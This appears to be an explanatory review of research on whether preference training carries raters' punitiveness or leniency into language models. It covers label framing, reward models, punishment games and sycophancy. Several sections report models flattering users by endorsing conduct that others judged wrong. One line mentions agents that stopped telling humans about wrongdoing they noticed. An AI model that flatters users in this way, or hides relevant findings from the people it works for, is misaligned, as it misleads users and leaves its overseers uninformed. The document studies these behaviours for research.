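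Foreign raters may also be too lenient. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a language model played evaluators from six regions and scored how harmful culturally specific items were. Each evaluator gave items from its own region higher harm scores than the other five did on average. The gap was largest for North American items (7.52 against 6.17 out of 10) and smallest for South Asian ones (8.10 against 7.52). These scores are weak evidence because they come from a model imitating people. But it's plausible that foreign raters often miss an offence that local people would notice at once, and so see no reason for a stern reply.

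Differences between employers can be mistaken for differences between countries. Wang and colleagues used one contractor for their general, science and coding tasks and another for tasks in languages other than English. Raters in the multilingual group more often said that one reply was only slightly better. The researchers suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Someone who didn't know that the groups had different contractors and prompts might conclude that English speakers are more judgmental. Politics, race and sex could also affect ratings, as well as nationality.

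### Raters in one society, users in another

Some moral training data come from a single country. Social Chemistry 101 is a collection of 292,000 everyday moral rules, some taken from advice columns and from internet forums where people confess or ask whether they were in the wrong. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) notes that only US residents annotated it. One task was to estimate how many people would agree with a rule, and the annotators presumably had other Americans in mind. But on the 400 rules the paper examined, the annotators agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so a model trained on these answers can't be said to have learned the American view.

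The results of Henrich and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose a company hires Gusii raters for a chatbot that Tsimane villagers use. A villager writes that his neighbour received a day's wages to share with another man and kept all the money. The chatbot can give a harsh reply, that the neighbour deserves to lose part of the money, or a mild one, that the villager should leave him alone. Assume that people prefer the harsh reply if they would have paid to punish a player who gave nothing, as 90% of the Gusii and 28% of the Tsimane would have. Also assume that the model starts by giving both replies equally often, and that β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that starting point, is 0.5.

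| Raters | Prefer the harsh reply | Reward gap in favour of harshness | Harsh replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusii | 90% | 2.20 | 99% |
| Tsimane | 28% | −0.94 | 13% |
| Half from each | 59% | 0.36 | 67% |

Tsimane users would almost always get the harsh reply, although most Tsimane would prefer the other one. Hiring half the raters from each society would still leave the model harsh two-thirds of the time. The company would do better to have Tsimane raters judge Tsimane users' prompts, so that the reward model could learn both standards. That works only if the prompt gives some sign of where the user lives, and many prompts don't.

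This calculation is close to a worst case because it uses the two ends of the range that Henrich and colleagues found. Graduates in two large countries probably differ less. The calculation also assumes that paying to punish is the same as preferring a harsh reply, which nobody has tested.

Even if the figures were exactly right, the difference between the Gusii and the Tsimane wouldn't show which society, if either, is wrong about how harshly to punish. The Gusii raters are too harsh by the standard of Tsimane opinion, but they might stand by every verdict on reflection. By the standard of deterrence, both societies are too lenient. A player who kept all 100 units could lose only 30, which left him with 70, while an equal split would have left him with 50, so keeping everything paid better even if punishment was certain.

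People can still have good reasons to criticise how a society punishes. The students in Athens paid to fine one another but contributed no more than they did without fines, which is a poor result by anyone's standard. Marlowe and colleagues point out that members of the Taliban who punish a woman for not covering her head are also third-party punishers. Most people who object to this would still object if the penalty were small, because they reject the rule itself.

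## Experiments that follow judgments from annotators into models

Raters' judgments reach users only if the model learns them in training. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) traced judgments from the people who made them to the finished models, which were small classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) rather than chatbots. Some of these classifiers flagged more rule-breaking than people did, even though the people who labelled their training data had never judged that anyone broke a rule.

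### Features and verdicts

The researchers made up four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they took 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets and recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty workers labelled every item in each of two conditions.

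In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't see the rule, and nothing in the task suggested that their answers would decide whether someone had broken it. The researchers then applied the rule, recording a violation whenever a worker had ticked any feature. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

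The descriptive labels contained more violations in all four settings, even though the two methods ought to agree, because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. For meals and dogs, the share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on average, and for clothes and comments it was less than 8 points higher. The two methods mostly disagreed more on doubtful cases. Of the meals whose descriptive labels were at least 20% split, 63% got significantly different labels under the two methods.

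Workers in the normative condition knew more about the situation, which might have changed, for example, how much bare skin they counted as a lot. To check this, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the setting but still asked them only about the features, and the gap remained. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers asked if an item broke the rule or complied with it, or whether workers gave their verdict before or after they listed the features.

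Careless clicking could explain part of the gap, because workers in the descriptive condition answered three questions about each item, and one wrong answer was enough to mark it as a violation. If workers tick the wrong box 5% of the time, they will mislabel an item with none of the banned features 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5% when they answer a single question. But careless clicks should affect clear cases as much as doubtful ones, so they are unlikely to be the main cause.

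The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they deliver a verdict, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. If a worker thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, she should report a violation only when she is more than 75% sure of it. If she is only asked whether a meal is high in sugar, both mistakes are equally bad, and she can say yes whenever she is more than 50% sure. She would then label a meal that she thinks is 60% likely to count as sugary as high in sugar, but she wouldn't report it as a violation. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure how bad workers thought each mistake was.

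It also helps answer a question that Toribio-Flórez and colleagues could not settle, whether doubt restrains people because they fear being unfair or because they want to save money. The Mechanical Turk workers could not save money by acquitting someone, so fear of being unfair is probably enough to restrain people, at least when the rules are this mild.

### From labels to a harsher classifier

The researchers trained classifiers on each set of labels, using the ResNet-50 network for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They then tested the classifiers on new items, treating workers' direct verdicts as the correct answers. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people saw none. For example, the descriptive classifier predicted violations about 13.5 percentage points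 more often than the normative one on comments that mentioned men, and about 14.6 points more often on comments that mentioned women.

The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, so this comparison is less certain than the general pattern.

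These classifiers gave harsher verdicts than similar people give when they judge a case directly. The harshness came from how the researchers turned descriptions into verdicts, not from anyone's wish to punish. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it asked raters whether each user's message mentions a lie and whether it mentions a loss to someone else, then trained the model to reply sternly whenever both answers were yes. The model would reply sternly to the man with the motorbike and to a woman who told her sister that a broken vase had been cheap, even though the raters would have condemned neither of them.

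So a harsh model doesn't prove that its raters were punitive. Replacing them with more forgiving people wouldn't fix this kind of harshness, though changing the question they are asked might. The experiment is also weak evidence against the idea that anonymous strangers are eager to condemn, because these workers became more lenient when asked to judge. But a large dog in a small apartment provokes little moral outrage, and the workers decided only whether someone had broken a rule, not what should happen to that person.

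### Later work on language models

No later study appears to have repeated this training experiment with a chatbot, but several have tested parts of it. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models judged whether people in short stories had broken a rule. Changes to the instructions and to the labels on the answer scale shifted the models' verdicts significantly, though the verdicts still depended on both the wording and the purpose of the rule, as people's do. The researchers prompted the models but didn't train them, so the results show that the form of a question affects how severely a model judges, but not whether the form of the training labels does.

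*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compares models' answers to descriptive and normative versions of the same scenarios. Its design is close to that of Balagopalan and colleagues, but its scenarios test whether a model favours privileged or marginalised groups and don't involve rule-breaking.

*Follow the Norm* (2026) fine-tuned some language models on text about following norms and others on text about breaking them, then compared the reasons the models gave for actions. The models trained on norm-breaking text used 2.1 times as many words about self-interest. The norm-breaking examples were also more than twice as long, so a simple word count may exaggerate the change. But the moral slant of the training text seems to have carried over, so it is plausible that a punitive slant would too.

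### Training on different groups of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for the largest of these experiments, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). Each participant read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. This produced 27,375 ratings. Some of the replies were offensive because they came from a model without safety training. When several people rated the same reply, they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

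Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds and not average scores.)

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings, mostly with direct preference optimisation. They also trained models on coarser versions of the rating scale and with different ways of handling disagreement, to see how much the study's design mattered. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' replies. In the table, 0.05 is about five percentage points.

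| Training data | Compared with | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | Men's ratings | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings | Conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
| White participants' ratings | Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness higher by 0.046 |
| Five-point scale | Two-point scale | Toxicity lower by 0.044 |
| All ratings kept | Majority vote | Toxicity lower by 0.084 |
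| All ratings kept | Only unanimous ratings kept | Toxicity lower by 0.203 |

The choice of raters changed the models, but less than some of the technical choices did. The last row probably exaggerates the value of disagreement, because people disagreed about most replies that several of them had rated, so keeping only the unanimous ones discards much of the data. The comparison with majority voting is more reliable. Averaging the ratings also leaves a single label for each reply, but it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating (by 0.229 compared with 0.242).

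None of the outcomes measures punitiveness, and toxicity is a poor substitute for it. A reply can politely advise a user to report his brother to the police for a small theft, and a rater who hates thieves might score it as civil. Raters who judge replies strictly can even make a model less harsh towards wrongdoers. Women judged the offensive replies more strictly than men did, and their ratings produced less toxic models. A rater with the same standards would presumably mark down the reply that calls the man with the motorbike a thief and a false friend.

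The results for emotional awareness are also difficult to interpret. Conservatives and Black participants gave the replies higher marks, but models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps people who give nearly every reply a high mark provide less information about which replies are better. Or GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may rate emotional awareness more as White liberals do. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation unless the experts were mixed in race and politics. A study of punitiveness would have the same problem if a language model decided which replies were too harsh.

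### How far preferences move a model

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before training it on preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested which of these two stages sets a model's values. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, pausing repeatedly to ask them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

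Training on example answers changed the models quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share had nearly peaked after 9% of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers. Neither dataset was meant to teach values. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 partly on human ratings, so one company's raters may influence another company's model without seeing its replies.

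Preference training on two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems a little too strong, since in their own figures the share of supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points with one algorithm and 27 with another. The changes were smaller on most of the topics they report. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected replies usually differed in style or length but took much the same position.

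They then created a dataset in which the two replies to each of 9,453 prompts took opposite sides, and always marked the same side as preferred. Direct preference optimisation now raised the share of supportive answers about immigration by 53 points when the preferred side was the one the model already leaned towards. When the opposite side was preferred, the training moved the model only part of the way towards it. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have traditionally used with a reward model, changed the share by no more than two points in either direction. Weakening the penalty β made the changes larger.

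In the example of the ten raters, an ideal algorithm turned a 55–45 split into 88% harsh replies. With PPO, a far more one-sided set of preferences barely changed a real model, so amplification on that scale is not automatic. Ali and colleagues saw a similar difference between algorithms. When they trained for lower toxicity and more emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, but GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020.

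The same results suggest that punitive ratings could do the most damage when the replies being compared give opposite advice, as they do in the motorbike case about exposing the man. That kind of contrast did change models. If two replies to a confession differ only in length, a punitive rater has no harsher one to prefer. Because the example answers had so much influence, a few people who write stern answers might affect a model more than a larger number who only prefer them. Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 post by Engels and others that reports a similar pattern for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

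### What reward models bring from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so some of its values may come from that text and not from raters. To look for such values, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten public reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. One developer had built two of these reward models, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

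The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and to words for violent crimes and the people who commit them. But both models also gave very low scores to ordinary words for minorities, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear often in replies that raters reject, and that the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves. Similarly, if raters reject many replies that calmly explain how to steal, a reward model might learn to penalise any calm reply about theft, including replies that raters would not want penalised, such as a good one to a thief who wants to make amends.

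Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up with 54 versions of the prompt and lists of words that psychologists use to study values. Reward models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, authority and fairness, while those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, care, loyalty and sanctity. These rankings are weak evidence that a Llama-based reward model would be sterner with a cheat, because a model could rank the word "fairness" highly without favoring punishment for people who act unfairly.

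To find the cause, the researchers first examined the underlying language models and found the same difference between achievement and relationships before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but didn't close. They estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, differed from the other two. Two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

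Two companies could buy the same ratings and end up with reward models of different severity if they started from different language models. An experiment on raters therefore has to start every reward model from the same language model, or researchers may attribute to the raters an effect that came from pretraining. The gap did narrow as the models were trained on more comparisons, so human choices evidently shift a reward model's values as well as its stylistic preferences.

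### How much of the data concerns wrongdoing

The amount of preference data matters because perhaps only a small part of it concerns wrongdoing. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined three datasets that developers had used to train models. Five researchers sorted 6,501 conversations from one of them, Anthropic's published human preference data, into seven groups of values, then trained a classifier on the results and applied it to all three datasets. Most of the material was about finding information or gaining knowledge. The group covering justice and the rights of people and animals was the smallest in all three, at 1.76% of the Anthropic data, 0.17% of the second dataset and 0.04% of the third.

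The audit measures what the conversations were about, not which treatment of the subject raters preferred, so these figures don't show that raters care little about justice. The share in the Anthropic data was 1.76% among both the chosen and the rejected replies, as expected, because the two versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply. The audit probably also undercounts wrongdoing. For example, when a user said he wanted to rob his dentist, the researchers put the conversation under duty and accountability, a group that made up 9.5% of the conversations they sorted by hand.

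Even 1.76% of the Anthropic data is about 3,000 comparisons. If raters made them independently and preferred the harsher reply 55% of the time, the result would be more than five standard errors from a tie, so a reward model would have enough evidence to learn the preference. But 3,000 is far below the 100,000 or so comparisons needed to reduce differences between pretrained models. That threshold was for broad values, and a narrower lesson about confessions might need fewer examples. The less data there is on a subject, the more a model's behaviour is likely to depend on what it learned before.

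Newer methods examine what raters prefer. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) uses software to break text into recurring features and find which ones are associated with a response being chosen. Raters' preferences differ a good deal between datasets. Reddit users like informality and jokes, while the people who rated Anthropic's data dislike them. Users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous models' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. By the standard of most developers, these voters are too permissive. Relabelling the harmful examples improved the trained model's safety by 37% without any loss in general performance.

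That is good evidence that correcting labels changes behaviour, but the correction made the labels stricter, and the worry about punitive raters would call for making them less strict. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses another method, which turns a set of preferences into short written principles that may reveal raters' biases. If a principle such as "choose the reply that condemns the wrongdoer" appeared, it would be an obvious warning sign.

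### How SEAL measures what a reward model rewards

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, developed a way to measure how much a reward model values a particular feature of a reply. They compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One had learned from data on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. The other had learned from the same data plus Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Differences between the two should therefore come mostly from those comparisons. The method works like this:

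1. GPT-4 Turbo reads every conversation and records whether the last reply has each of 19 features, for example whether it is harmless, eloquent or a refusal.
2. Each reward model scores every conversation.
3. A regression estimates how many points each feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

In symbols, the score of a reply to prompt i is

r = αᵢ + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + ε

where each t is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is whatever the features leave unexplained. (These βs have nothing to do with the penalty β.) The term αᵢ gives each prompt its own baseline, so the estimates depend on how the scores of two replies to the same prompt differ. A pair in which both replies have a feature, or neither does, contributes nothing to the estimate for that feature.

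Revel and colleagues call each β a feature imprint. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first reward model and 2.09 in the second. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless reply would beat an otherwise identical harmful one 30% of the time in the first model and 89% in the second. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the comparisons evidently made the reward model give more weight to harmlessness and less to eloquence.

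None of the listed features covers condemnation or punishment. The closest is whether a reply contains an insult, which might catch the name-calling in the motorbike case but not the advice to tell everyone. Adding a feature for replies that urge a penalty would be easy. If its imprint came out at 0.20, the reward model would favour punishment as much as in the example of the ten raters. But GPT-4 Turbo would have to recognise such replies reliably. When the researchers repeated part of the labelling with two other language models, the labels mostly agreed on harmlessness but agreed poorly on sentiment and eloquence. Whether a reply urges a penalty is probably easier to judge than whether it is eloquent, but someone would need to check.

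Revel and colleagues also found that in 26% of pairs, the second reward model gave the higher score to the reply the human had rejected. In 8% of pairs, the first model agreed with the human and the second did not. GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with the human choice in the same cases, so some of these choices may be raters' mistakes that the reward model did not learn. In many pairs, the two replies were nearly impossible to tell apart. If reward models don't learn choices that conflict with the rest of the data, they might not learn the judgments of a few unusually punitive raters either, but they would probably still learn a punitive tendency that most raters share.

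Agreement with the human choices also fell, from 74% to 71%, when the researchers had a language model rewrite a sample of replies without changing their meaning. Changes in how positive the replies sounded explained part of the drop. Stern replies generally sound less positive than mild ones, so a reward model that favors a positive tone would score condemnation lower, regardless of what raters think of cheats.

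### The missing experiment

Training carries human judgments into models. Balagopalan and colleagues showed this by changing the question annotators were asked, and Ali and colleagues showed it by changing who answered. The comparison of the two OpenAssistant models shows that it also happens in reward models. In these cases, researchers did not vary how punitive the ratings were or whether raters were anonymous, and they did not measure whether a trained model treated wrongdoers more harshly.

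An experiment that did all this would be fairly straightforward. Researchers could write a few hundred confessions and complaints, each with a harsh and a mild reply matched for length and practical help. They would randomly assign raters to work anonymously or to expect to explain their choices to someone, and have both groups compare the same replies. As baselines, they would survey the public on the same pairs and ask the raters again a week later. They would train a reward model on each group's choices and then use it to train a chatbot, starting from the same language model every time, and count the chatbot's harsh replies to new confessions. Several training runs per group would show how much the chatbots differ by chance.

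The rating stage needn't be enormous. If one group chose the harsh option 50% of the time and the other 55%, the researchers would need about 1,560 independent choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because choices made by the same person tend to be similar.

A cheaper version could leave out the raters. Researchers would set the share of pairs in which the harsh reply wins at 40, 50 or 60%, train a chatbot on each version of the data, and measure how much its answers change. This would test only how ratings affect the model, but it would replace the invented numbers in the ten-rater example with measured ones, which the results on PPO suggest could be much smaller.

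## Tests of whether trained models are harsher than people

Tests of trained models give mixed results on whether they are harsher than people. Models predict more punishment than people do, and in games several of them impose more. But they excuse users whom other people would blame, and in one recent experiment agents that noticed wrongdoing largely stopped telling humans about it. None of these tests varied the ratings that the models had learned from, so they can't show whether raters caused these results.

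### Predicting how others will react

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how people respond when someone breaks a social norm. They took 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday moral rules, and recruited 871 raters through the survey platform Prolific. For each situation, raters said how the offender would feel, and how close friends and relatives, acquaintances, and strangers would feel and act. The possible actions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender, telling an authority, staying away, and praising the offender. Each rater judged three situations, so each situation received about six sets of answers.

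| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Close friend or relative | 22% | 35% |
| Acquaintance or coworker | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People expected strangers to stay out of it, but they didn't think strangers were indifferent. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions they attributed to strangers, compared with 47% for close friends and relatives. They seem to have thought strangers would disapprove more but had less business interfering.

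Six models answered the same questions and expected much more interference than people did. They predicted too much gossip and too many angry words, and the openly available models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. The commercial models leaned towards inaction when the observer was a stranger, but predictions of behaviour still got worse as social distance increased. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint. The models therefore both predicted and recommended harsher punishment than people expect and approve of.

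The models also attributed less shame and guilt, feelings that make people gentler, to an offender's close friends and relatives. These made up about 19% of the emotions in people's answers, but only 4 to 11% in the models' answers. The brother of the man who lied about the motorbike, for example, might be ashamed of him and press him to pay the money back. A model that predicts only anger from the brother will probably miss that possibility.

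The models differed a good deal in how they predicted strangers' reactions. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, predicted 96% of the reactions that people expected from strangers, but only 69% of its predictions were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 73% of them, and 80% of its predictions were correct. (These figures seem to concern emotions, because the models did far worse at predicting what strangers would do.) Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the number of reactions a model predicted for each one that people expected, which is about 1.39 for Llama and 0.91 for Claude. On this measure, Llama was harsher than people expected strangers to be, and Claude was slightly milder. Claude also rated the situations as less wrong than people did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was more like Llama and tended to predict too many reactions. Rai and colleagues warn that a model as cautious as Claude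 may miss justified anger and stay passive when someone ought to step in.

People's expectations are an imperfect baseline because, as Rai and colleagues point out, people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. In the real conflicts that Pedersen and colleagues asked about, at most an estimated 6% of observers punished the wrongdoer, even among those who cared most about the victim. If the raters already expected too much punishment, the models were even further from what people actually do. A user who asks a chatbot how her colleagues will react to a mistake could end up believing they are much less forgiving than they are.

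Rai and colleagues suggest several causes of the bias: internet text contains more outrage than restraint, later training may reward decisive answers, and safety policies may encourage open condemnation. But they tested only models that had already been through later training, and they say they can't tell whether the bias began there or in pretraining. The experiments on reward models showed that values from pretraining can persist through later training, so raters are only one possible cause.

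### Punishing in games

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured punishment itself rather than predictions that others will punish. In the study, 1,159 Chinese-speaking adults and 4,068 model agents played a third-party punishment game. The agents were copies of four models, all now old, from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each received a description of one human participant, including age, gender and psychological traits.

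In each round, one player split 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out everything the first player had kept. Every observer judged 60 of these splits.

The models punished more often than people did. For the same division and price, OpenAI's o3-mini had about 12 times a person's odds of punishing, and DeepSeek-R1 had about 45 times. If a person had a 50% chance of punishing, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%.

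The models also failed to distinguish small wrongs from larger ones. People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models seldom punished a 15–15 split, but their punishment jumped at 16–14 and stayed high through 20–10. Rai and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictions of sanctions. People predicted that sanctions would become gradually more likely as an observer's feelings grew stronger, while several models predicted nearly certain sanctions when those feelings were moderate.

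This is far harsher than deterrence requires. A player who keeps 16 points gains one point over an equal split and risks losing all 16, so keeping the extra point lowers the player's expected score whenever the chance of punishment is above one in 16. Observers could only take everything or nothing, though, so a model could not take just two points from a slightly greedy player. People faced the same choice and were more willing to leave small offences unpunished.

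The cost of punishing deterred the models less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the cost was higher. This is weaker evidence of severity, because a model has no use for points. People had little at stake too, since 10 points were worth a tenth of a yuan, but they could spend the money. Having nothing to lose by punishing made the models more like raters than the human players were.

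Observers in the main study rated their own feelings before deciding. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, both people and models punished less. In another test, people punished slightly more (about a fifth of a standard deviation) after reporting their feelings than after solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid. The statistical test seems to have counted each of the 142 people about ten times, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The result is still a reason to be cautious about asking raters how a case makes them feel.

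Liu and colleagues interpret the effect on models as evidence that emotion guides their choices. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a very negative number tends to respond harshly afterward. The effect could account for all of GPT-3.5's extra severity, since subtracting it from the gap in the main study leaves GPT-3.5 less punitive than people. After the same adjustment, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 remain much more punitive than people. This is only a rough check because the estimates come from separate regressions.

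Another experiment found the same model less harsh. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, ran almost the same game with 54 people and five models. Two of the researchers worked on both studies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average, but they punished more than people when the division was very unfair and refrained when it was fair. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal divisions almost regardless of what it cost to punish. Qwen 2.5, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely punished anyone. Because the models differ this much, a single figure for how punitive "AI" is would mean little.

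Reasoning before answering might make models less harsh. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer with similar models that answer directly. In one game, the model observed one player take 30 points from another, who lost 50, and could spend 6 points to take 30 from the taker. In the other, the model had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it could spend points to impose the same penalty. Each model played each game 100 times.

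| Models (direct answer, then reasoning) | Punished as an observer | Punished as a victim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 98, then 59 | 13, then 4 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, then 81 | 100, then 74 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 95, then 100 | 90, then 79 |

Reasoning made OpenAI's and Google's models punish less as observers. It made DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet punish less as victims but more as observers. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning models were closer to people in how they weighed price, but DeepSeek-R1 still punished far more often than people did.

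Even where reasoning reduced punishment, it may not have made the model more merciful. The o1 model also contributed to a group project in only 20 of 100 games, compared with 96 for GPT-4o. It seems to have been saving its points, much like the students with the sealed envelopes, and that kind of restraint is unlikely to carry over to giving advice.

People generally punish more on their own behalf than on a stranger's, but GPT-4o punished in 98 games as an observer and only 13 as a victim. This may reflect a view about stealing more than zeal on behalf of others, because the observer saw someone take points, while the victim only failed to receive any. Li and Shirado didn't test people, so their figures can't show which models are too harsh by human standards. The penalty took back exactly what the thief had gained, which is hardly excessive as a deterrent.

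Liu and colleagues expect models to become more like people as they improve. But in a survey of moral values, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that more capable models differed more from a nationally representative sample of people. That survey didn't measure punishment, and none of the games included a model from 2026, so how current models would play is unknown.

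### Excusing the user

The person who tells a chatbot about a wrong is usually involved in it, and in such cases the chatbot often judges too leniently. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users vote. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a test of leading models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The test counted only explicit approval, and the models still endorsed the writers' actions too often by the forum's standard.

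The forum's votes are a debatable standard. Its voters choose to judge strangers, so they may be harsher than the wider public, and a kinder model might match the public's judgments better. But most posts the forum votes against probably describe some real fault, and a model that tells all their writers they did nothing wrong would be too lenient by almost anyone's standard.

A kind tone can also look like leniency. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tests four common measures of sycophancy on posts from the same forum. The researchers rewrote human comments to engage more openly with the poster's point of view while reaching the same conclusion. The rewritten comments scored as more sycophantic, so these measures partly reflect politeness.

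A better measure considers only whether the reply blames the user. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), an AI judge ignores politeness and empathy and checks whether the reply suggests, even partially or implicitly, that the user did something wrong. Advice to stop or correct some behaviour counts as blame. By this test, the milder reply to the man with the motorbike isn't sycophantic. The paper finds that emotional context makes models more sycophantic, so a user who confesses in distress may hear less about the fault than one who states the same facts calmly.

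Raters could easily produce this leniency. A rater who compares two replies to a confession reads the conversation from the user's point of view and doesn't hear from the person the user cheated. If the rater asks which reply the user would be happier to receive, the forgiving one is more likely to win. Approval of bad conduct could then spread in the same way as the agreement with factual mistakes that Shapira and colleagues studied. Feedback from users would favor leniency more strongly than feedback from paid raters, since a user who has just confessed is judging replies about himself.

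A rival explanation is that much of the leniency comes from the text models learn from, and that raters who wanted frank answers from a machine would reduce it. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers had models state what they assumed about a user. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. The researchers could also make replies more or less sycophantic by adjusting the models' internal representations of such assumptions, which is evidence that the assumptions help cause the behaviour. The researchers argue that models learn these assumptions from conversations between people, who often want reassurance from one another, whereas people who put the same question to an AI expect a more objective answer.

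Whatever the cause, developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though it qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. Developers have to make sure that training a model not to flatter users doesn't lead it to scold them.

### When the wrongdoer is somebody else

A simple model of raters predicts that trained models can be too harsh in one test and too lenient in another. In it, two things affect a rater's choice between a harsh and a mild reply. A punitive lean, p, favours the reply that condemns the wrongdoer, and a wish to please the user, a, favours the reply that takes the user's side. Both are measured in log-odds, the same scale as the gap between reward scores.

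If the user confesses, the harsh reply condemns the wrongdoer but goes against the user, so the log-odds that the rater chooses it are p − a. If the user complains about someone else, the harsh reply condemns the wrongdoer and sides with the user, both of which the rater likes, so the log-odds are p + a. The table uses invented values, with a = 0.6, a penalty β of 0.5, and an even split of harsh and mild replies before training.

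| Raters | Situation | Raters choose the harsh reply | Harsh replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly punitive (p = 0.2) | User confesses | 40% | 31% |
| Slightly punitive (p = 0.2) | User complains about someone else | 69% | 83% |
| Not punitive (p = 0) | User confesses | 35% | 23% |
| Not punitive (p = 0) | User complains about someone else | 65% | 77% |

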